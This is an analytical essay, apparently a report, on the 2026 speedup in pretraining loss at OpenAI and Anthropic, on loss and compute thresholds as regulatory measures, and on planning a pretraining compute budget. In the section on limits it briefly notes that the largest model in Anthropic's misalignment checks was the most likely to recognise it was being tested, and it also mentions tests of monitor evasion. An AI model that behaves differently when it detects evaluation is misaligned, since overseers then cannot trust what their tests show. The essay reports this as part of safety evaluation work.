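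GPT-4.5's loss supports gw's account. OpenAI had already reached 0.876 in February 2025. From there, loss fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or 0.066 a year, which is three times the earlier rate rather than seven times. With an assumed floor of 0.5 and the exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula, that fall would take about eight times the effective compute, a fairly ordinary increase between generations. This estimate is rough because the exponent comes from web text and nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for its code.

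A record of past losses gives little indication of how much of the gain came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the two. If losses fell much faster than the added compute can explain, the methods must have improved.

AI systems may also have done some of the research, since coding agents became much more useful over the same months, but a loss curve can't show whether people or AI found an improvement. Pachocki expects AI to help more in the future. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays the forecast of a burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

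The next forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from its internal model's 0.732 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in about two and a half to four months. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, that would take between one and a half and two and a half years. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the pace should slow once it is gone. If AI research assistance caused the speedup, the pace could hold or increase.

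### Could the break be an artifact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how the company measured loss. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers have emphasized code more in training recent models. A model trained this way would do better on the test even if it had improved much less at predicting other text.

Evidence from open models counts against this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss on nine datasets in three groups: web text, code and miscellaneous text. All of the text was more recent than the models' training data. Models that did well on one group usually did well on the others, and the main results hardly depended on which group Ivanov used. This evidence isn't conclusive for OpenAI, which may have shifted its training toward code more than the developers of these models did.

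OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small, so it may not represent other code well. But every model is tested on the same passages, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses and largely cancels out when the models are compared. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if it did not correct for this, the break could look sharper than it was. If the new tokens are 5% longer on average, for example, a loss of 0.904 per new token equals 0.861 per old token. The loss would then have improved by about 0.05 from GPT-4's 0.91, although the uncorrected figures look flat. The trend before 2026 would be steeper and the change in 2026 smaller. The tokenizer change could not have produced the fall in 2026 itself, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

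### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss record on December 4, and having a second company's record helps to show whether the whole industry sped up. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two records but not the values. Anthropic's much lower losses therefore don't mean that its models predict better.

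The table gives values reported by 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
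| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. It fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November. The released models show only part of this drop. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.013 below that of Mythos Preview, while the internal model's is 0.025 below.

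METR similarly found, according to Techkoll, that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was rather flat and Anthropic's kept falling. That fits gw's account, since a company that had not stalled would have less to catch up on. The apparent speedup at Anthropic also makes it less likely that OpenAI's is purely a measurement artifact, though a growing emphasis on code could have affected both records.

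### The same loss with very different scores

Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's own models are the clearest example.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

(Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, so comparisons within one company are safer than between the two.)

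GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If regulators had blocked models with a loss below 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

The Claude Sonnet models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Three releases in a row had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose by 10.5 points. There is also a reversal among the later Claude models, where the internal model of August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower.

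Loss predicts scores better when post-training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score 10 points higher, or 3.6 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. At that rate, the step from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have brought a gain of 50 points, but the actual gain was 27. A conversion rate taken from one pair of models doesn't carry over to another, even within the same company.

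### Why the capability indexes show no break

The low conversion rate in 2026 is part of a wider puzzle. If loss suddenly fell seven times as fast, one would expect ability to grow faster from about the same time, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, MCI, shows such a change. METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on December 5, in a research note that was reviewed less than METR's usual reports.

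They suggest that benchmark scores depend on both how well the base model predicts text and how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either ability would raise the scores. Loss reflects only how well the base model predicts text. overfeed.news notes OpenAI's statement that written reasoning doesn't lower the perplexity a model achieves.

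A larger gain from lower loss could offset a smaller gain from better use of output tokens. Suppose lower loss adds 3 points to a company's score one year and better use of output tokens adds 12, and the next year they add 11 and 4. The score rises by 15 points both years, even though loss falls much faster in the second.

The explanation fits OpenAI's record, in which scores rose through 2024 and 2025 while loss stayed flat. Its weakness is that it requires one source of progress to slow down at about the time the other speeds up. This need not be a coincidence, because a company has limited researchers and chips and may have put them into reasoning while pretraining was stalled. If the explanation is right, OpenAI's scores on tasks that models must answer immediately, without reasoning, should have begun to rise faster in early 2026.

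A simpler explanation for part of the mismatch may be that a frontier index follows whichever company is ahead, as nostalgebraist pointed out about the earlier speedup. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 3 points below Fable 5.2 on AECI, so a faster pace at OpenAI would not necessarily raise the best score.

### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

Pairs of models show that ability can rise without a fall in loss, but not how fast this happens in general. Ivanov estimated the rate with a regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The formula was

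ECI = a − b·(loss of the base model) + c·(release date in years),

with the loss adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The constant c is the number of points by which the score rises each year among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, and dividing one by the other gives the 52% that appeared in the opening section. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

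Models released later usually have lower loss, so it is hard to separate the effects of loss and release date with only 19 models. Ivanov found that restricting the data to one developer could change the estimate considerably, though the change stayed within the margins of error. Release date is also a proxy for everything except pretraining loss, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

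The rate does not appear to be constant. o3 was released 11 months after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher at nearly equal loss. That is about 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's figure if the two indexes have similar scales. Reasoning models were introduced during that period. Ivanov's regression includes only reasoning models, so it describes progress after that change and could not have predicted it.

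Ivanov regards it as far from certain that the estimate applies to the leading companies. If it did, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Companies under a limit would have a strong reason to put more effort into post-training and longer reasoning, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss.

### When a measure becomes a limit

Anything that depends on loss as an honest signal has a further problem. Kaplan argues that a company could make its loss look worse without making its final models any less useful. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples:

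- The company could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining.
- It could add other training objectives alongside next-token prediction.
- It could use text diffusion, which generates text by gradually refining it and doesn't minimize the usual loss.
- It could let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text.

Customers don't choose models by their loss, so none of this would cost the company much. Lowering a capability score would mean either selling a worse product or lying about it, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. Ivanov gives an extreme example of the same weakness. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs there, but it can be arbitrarily capable in other respects.

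A limit would also change what companies work on. Lorica notes that they could spend the wait looking for better ways to train, so they could move quickly once the limit rose. They could also train smaller base models and apply more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic's automated checks for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, included four models from the same round of post-training. They scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order from the smallest base model to the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

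Loss therefore predicts ability most reliably while nobody has a reason to change the relation between them. A curve fitted to today's records could stop predicting ability as soon as companies had to keep their loss above a set threshold.

### Training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

On the same day as Kaplan's article, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to 机器之心, these include models that advanced the frontier, and many used far less. At the October rental price used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million, so the final training run for most of these models cost less than that in chip rental.

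Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which has contributed so much to recent gains that training compute is now a far worse indicator of a model's ability than loss is. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for any single run. Anthropic gave no figure for any one model, so outsiders can't calculate how much its efficiency improved. But the disclosure makes it less likely that ever larger training runs explain the fall in Anthropic's loss.

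The disclosure matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models and bring safety duties. When legislators choose a number like this, they are making a forecast that dangerous abilities will need at least that much compute. Better methods make the forecast wrong in a predictable direction. If efficiency improves by a factor e each year, then after t years a developer can get the ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with only

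10²⁶ / e^t.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress if efficiency improves threefold each year, or one year if it improves tenfold. A lower threshold would also cover more developers whose models are well behind the frontier, because compute doesn't measure how well they used it.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements made after post-training: general capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test the internal models, which the public records show can be well ahead of released ones.

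Frontier AI can be expensive to develop even if the final training run is small. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

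## Planning a compute budget when extrapolation can fail

A developer has to set a budget even though the fitted curves may be wrong. How much money a wrong curve wastes depends mostly on how much the developer spends based on it.

Under the Chinchilla formula, if compute is split optimally between model size and data, avoidable loss falls as C^(−b), where C is compute. Dividing that loss by k therefore takes k^(1/b) times the compute. Halving it takes about 88 times the compute with DeepMind's original exponent of 0.155, and about 49 times with the 0.178 from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. The table applies both exponents to a developer whose last run cost $1 million.

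| Cut in avoidable loss | Cost with the original exponent | Cost with the refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.0 million | $1.8 million |
| 25% | $6.4 million | $5.0 million |
| 50% | $88 million | $49 million |
| 75% | $7.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

For a small step, the choice of exponent changes the cost by about a tenth. For a halving, a developer who budgets $49 million can buy only a little over half the compute it needs if the original exponent is right. The refit is also uncertain. If the errors in its two exponents are independent, one standard error in either direction changes the multiple for a halving to about 42 or 57.

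The floor matters even more if the goal is a particular loss. Reaching a loss of 1.88 takes about 10²⁶ FLOP ($190 million at the rental price used throughout) according to the refit, but about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP ($3.7 million) according to the original constants. A developer can avoid most of this error by forecasting the improvement over its own latest run instead of an absolute loss.

Keeping more than one fit also helps. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which runs the fitting program from a grid of initial values (4,500 combinations for the Chinchilla formula) and returns only the best result. Developers could also keep the fits that were nearly as good and check how much their forecasts differ at the model size they want to train.

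### Cheap to train or cheap to own

Minimizing training cost is the wrong goal for a model that many people will use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the compute for using a model to the compute for training it:

lifetime compute = 6·N·D + 2·N·D_use,

where D_use is the number of tokens the model reads and writes over its lifetime. Using the model takes two operations per parameter for each token instead of six, because nothing has to be adjusted afterward. They then look for the size that reaches a chosen loss with the least lifetime compute.

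In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. The results below for this example use DeepMind's unrounded constants.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²² |
| Compute for use (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
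| Total (FLOP) | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² |

The smaller model needs 16% more compute to train but about 16% less over its lifetime (Sardana and colleagues give 17%). Its total compute falls below the larger model's after roughly 640 billion tokens of use. With the refitted constants, the lifetime saving is larger, about 28%, so this decision doesn't depend on which fit is right. The saving grows with demand, but a better model needs more use before a smaller, longer-trained version saves compute. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of expected use, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of total compute by their own constants.

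The developer has to guess the demand before training. If nobody uses the smaller model, the developer has spent 16% more on training than the larger version would have cost. That loss is modest compared with spending years serving a model nearly twice as large as necessary.

How long to train a small model is less certain. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that loss kept falling, but more slowly than a law fitted to ordinary runs would predict. The fitted floor on loss was 0.17 when they used only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, and 1.45 when they used all the runs. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a scaling law for models trained this way must be fitted to data that includes long runs. Springer's experiments showed that very long pretraining can also make a small model worse after fine-tuning.

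### When new text runs out

Small models trained for longer need more text, and the supply of text is nearly fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If model size and data grow at the same rate, four times the compute requires twice the text. Developers therefore repeat text, and each full pass through it is called an epoch.

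Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what repetition is worth. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, finished with only 0.5% higher loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. They replace D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

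where U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the unique text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

This formula can't represent harm, and too much repetition does cause harm. Muennighoff and colleagues themselves saw loss rise partway through training in models that made 44 passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with single-pass runs of the same model. Where they could check, about a quarter of the repeated runs finished with a higher loss than one pass over the same text. A second pass was nearly as good as new text, with each token worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

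2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D counts the repeats. That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

| Study | Models | Repetition that still helped |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Up to 8.7 billion parameters | 4 passes nearly as good as new text; useful gains up to about 16 |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million unique tokens | 16 passes for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger, with strong weight decay |
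| Chai and Xiong | 23 million to 361 million parameters | Half the value of new text at about 4 to 10 passes |

Four passes look safe in most of these settings, but the best number depends on the model. When Chai and Xiong held the amount of text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 passes at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the amount of text grew with the model. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) also uses curves in which the best number changes with model size. The order of repetition matters too. Repeating one portion of the text before moving on to the next raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out.

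A fixed supply of text can limit how much compute is useful. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Beyond that point, within the range they tested, more compute raises the loss however the developer divides it between model size and passes.

A different training recipe can change that limit. Kim and colleagues found that the usual recipe overfits, meaning that the model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. They corrected this with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each update. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and loss then kept falling as models grew. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports a similar benefit, estimating R* at 7.75 with standard weight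 decay and 13.97 with strong weight decay.

Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that with unlimited compute, all their changes together would match the standard recipe's performance with 5.17 times less text. That estimate compares extrapolated limits, and most of the experiments used only 200 million tokens. A more practical result came from further training on mathematical text, where their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the default did with 73 billion. Averaging multiplies the compute needed to run the system, but they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight models of that size and kept 83% of the gain.

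### Picking a dataset with small runs

Small experiments can be good enough for choosing between datasets even when they can't forecast a score, because the developer only has to rank the datasets correctly. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often small experiments get the ranking right. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets with three random seeds each, although they stopped most of the repeat runs early. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, based on average scores across ten benchmarks.

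When Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets by training 150-million-parameter models on them, the dataset that did better was also better for billion-parameter models about 80% of the time. Each small model took about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter model, because every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter and so smaller models also used less data. They also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several sizes, and none was more accurate for the same compute. Unlike a ranking at one size, scaling laws can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, but the fitted curves were apparently too noisy for this to improve the results.

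The compute needed for reliable rankings depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC-Easy gave reliable rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, while BoolQ hardly helped until the models were almost as large as the target. Using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy raised the share of correct choices from about chance to 80% on two programming benchmarks, but didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

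Many of the wrong choices are probably between datasets of similar quality. Suppose the true scores of two datasets differ by one point and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. Comparing a single run of each identifies the better dataset 76% of the time, and averaging three runs of each raises this to 89%. If the true difference is three points, comparing single runs identifies the better dataset 98% of the time.

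Repetition can make such a comparison misleading. If a source of 50 billion excellent tokens makes up 20% of the training mixture, a trial on 100 billion tokens draws 20 billion from it and repeats nothing, but a final run on 2 trillion tokens goes through the source eight times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as a reason mixtures chosen in small experiments perform worse than expected at full scale. The remedy is to shrink the source to 2.5 billion tokens for the trial, so that the small model also sees it eight times.

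### Ladders, transferred settings and stopping rules

Developers limit the risk of a large run by approaching it through a ladder of smaller ones. A simple calculation shows how far a ladder can reach. Suppose a developer draws a straight line on logarithmic axes through the avoidable loss of two runs and extends it past the larger run by h times the distance between them. For small errors,

error in the forecast = (1 + h) × error in the larger run − h × error in the smaller run.

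With runs at 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, a 1% error in the larger run becomes a 1.5% error in a forecast for 10²³ FLOP (h = 0.5) and a 3% error in one for 10²⁶ FLOP (h = 2). A wrong floor adds further error. Lourie and colleagues got good forecasts only about one order of magnitude beyond their data. They recommend using a few widely separated sizes and leaving the largest out of the fit to test it.

Each step up in model size also needs new settings, and finding them through hundreds of trial runs of a large model would be too expensive. One solution is maximal update parametrization (μP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. A wider layer adds up more terms, so if every parameter changes by the same amount in an update, the layer's output changes much more. μP rescales the starting values and learning rates to cancel this effect. With Adam, a common optimizer, the learning rate for the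 inner layers is inversely proportional to their width, so a rate of 0.016 that worked at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 4,096. The developer can therefore tune a narrow model and calculate the settings for the wide one.

Another solution is to fit a formula to the best settings at several model sizes. The DataDecide models got their learning rates and batch sizes this way. Lourie and colleagues think many such methods work because large models are less sensitive to their settings. This is worth checking for each design, because in their comparison the share of good settings grew clearly with size for pre-norm networks but only slightly for post-norm ones, which suggests that post-norm networks would be harder to scale up.

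Before a large run, a developer should write down the expected loss, the margin of error and what it will do if the result falls outside that margin. Otherwise the developer can easily find a formula afterward that fits whatever happened. OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 is the best-known example of such a forecast, although the company made it shortly after training had begun. Writing down a forecast also helps catch mistakes, because a bug or a bad batch of text often shows up first as a loss slightly higher than expected.

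Rules for stopping weak runs early save money on experiments. Magnusson and colleagues found that unfinished runs were as useful for ranking datasets as finished runs that had used the same compute, so a developer can drop the weakest datasets early. The same rule would be risky in reinforcement learning, where the method that would eventually perform better can start out behind.

### Most of the money goes to experiments

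At the leading companies, this preparation can cost more than the final training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that developing a model, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. For GPT-4, they put the hardware and energy for the final run at $40 million and the hardware for the whole development at $90 million. Those hardware figures count only the value the chips lost while in use, whereas buying the chips and servers that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models they examined.

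Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at whole companies instead of single models.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

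Total spending was therefore 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs, well above most of the range that Cottier and colleagues gave. The two estimates measure different things, since a company's total includes basic research, synthetic data and models it never released. It also counts dollars instead of FLOP, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The shares are uncertain, particularly for MiniMax, where one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of final runs.

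The price of a final run is therefore a poor guide to the total cost of developing a model. For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the final run cost less than about $190 million in chip rental, but Epoch AI cites a report that the company had already spent $4.1 billion on training models, compared with total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025. A competitor that learns which methods worked can skip many failed experiments, so copying a result can cost much less than finding it.

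The split also affects forecasts that start from investment. If a company triples its research budget and the share for final runs rises from 10% to 20%, its final runs get six times the money. If the share instead falls to 5%, they get only 1.5 times as much. An investor who knows only the total can't tell where the company's next model will fall on a scaling curve.

### A plan for $10 million

Suppose a company has $10 million for compute, 3 trillion tokens of good text and an expected demand of 10 trillion tokens over the model's life. The prices below again assume $2.74 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of full speed. The company could divide the money like this:

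- $3.0 million for experiments
- $3.8 million for the final pretraining run, which buys 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- $1.7 million for post-training
- $1.5 million in reserve

The total is 2.6 times the cost of the final run, within the range that Cottier and colleagues estimated. The company is relying on published methods, so it can explore less than OpenAI does. The reserve would cover a 38% rise in rental prices during the final run, which is how much the price of one-year H100 contracts rose between October 2025 and March 2026.

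For a training budget of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a best size of 137 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, with a loss of 1.943. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 8.3 trillion tokens would reach a loss of 1.955 and use less than a third as much compute to run. Reaching 1.955 with the least training compute would take about 105 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compared with that 105-billion-parameter model, the 40-billion-parameter model saves enough compute in use to offset its extra training after about 6 trillion tokens, so it is the better choice for the 10 trillion tokens the company expects to process.

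Training would go through the company's text about 2.8 times, which the evidence on repetition suggests is safe. It would use 208 tokens per parameter, below the 430 at which Springer's team saw no harm from long pretraining in 7-billion-parameter models. But the formula may overestimate the benefit of training this long, so every run on the ladder should use the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

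| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Rental per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 83 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ | $380 | 256 to tune settings, 75 to compare 25 datasets |
| 1.3 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | $3,800 | 64 to tune settings, 15 to compare the best 5 datasets |
| 4 billion | 830 billion | 2 × 10²² | $38,000 | 16 to check settings and datasets |
| 12.6 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2 × 10²³ | $380,000 | 2, one for each of the best 2 datasets |
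| 40 billion | 8.3 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ | $3.8 million | 1 |

The experiments cost $1.8 million in total if the hardware runs at 40% of full speed, or $2.9 million at a more realistic 25%. Each small run should use a sample of the text small enough that the model also goes through it 2.8 times. For example, the 0.4-billion-parameter models would train on 30 billion unique tokens.

The company should extrapolate loss by only a factor of ten in compute at a time. It would first fit a curve to the losses of the three smallest models, register a forecast for the 12.6-billion-parameter model and compare the forecast with the result. This would test the method on a tenfold extrapolation using a tenth of the final run's compute. The company would then refit the curve with all four models and register a forecast for the final run.

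That forecast should be a change from the last measured loss. The refitted constants and DeepMind's original ones predict losses that differ by 0.07, but the improvements they predict for the final step are close, at 0.07 and 0.08 respectively. A margin of 0.02 covers the difference between those two improvements and leaves some room for noise. It is also small enough to be useful, because a loss 0.02 too high would be equivalent to wasting more than half of the final run's compute.

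Benchmark forecasts need wider margins. Five points either way is reasonable for tasks on which the smaller models have improved steadily, since average errors in published tests are about 2 to 4 points. If models still score at chance on a task at 12.6 billion parameters, the company should leave that task out of the business case. It needs separate trial runs to estimate the gain from post-training, because pretraining loss doesn't predict it. Post-training also delivers less compute per dollar. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips at 5% to 20% of full speed, and at 10% the $1.7 million buys about a ninth as many FLOP as the final pretraining run uses.

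Some results should change the plan:

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| The 12.6-billion-parameter model misses its forecast by more than 0.02 | Postpone the final run and look for faults in the settings, data or code |
| The two best datasets swap places between 4 and 12.6 billion parameters | Repeat the comparison with another seed before choosing |
| Repeated text does clearly worse than new text in a 4-billion-parameter trial | Buy more text, or train a larger model on fewer tokens |
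| Expected use falls below 6 trillion tokens | Train a larger model on less text |
| Chips run at 30% of full speed instead of 40% | Use the reserve, or cut the final run by a quarter |
| The final run's loss stays above its expected path | Pause, and restart from a saved copy once the cause is clear |

Cutting the final run by a quarter would raise the loss by only about 0.007, so the company shouldn't borrow money to keep the run at its planned size. An unnoticed fault can raise the loss by much more.

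Before starting the final run, the company should also post-train the better 12.6-billion-parameter model and try it on the actual work. If that model is good enough, the company can save the $3.8 million and serve a model that costs less than a third as much to run. If it isn't, the company will know which tasks the model fails and can judge whether lowering the loss by 0.07 is likely to fix those failures.
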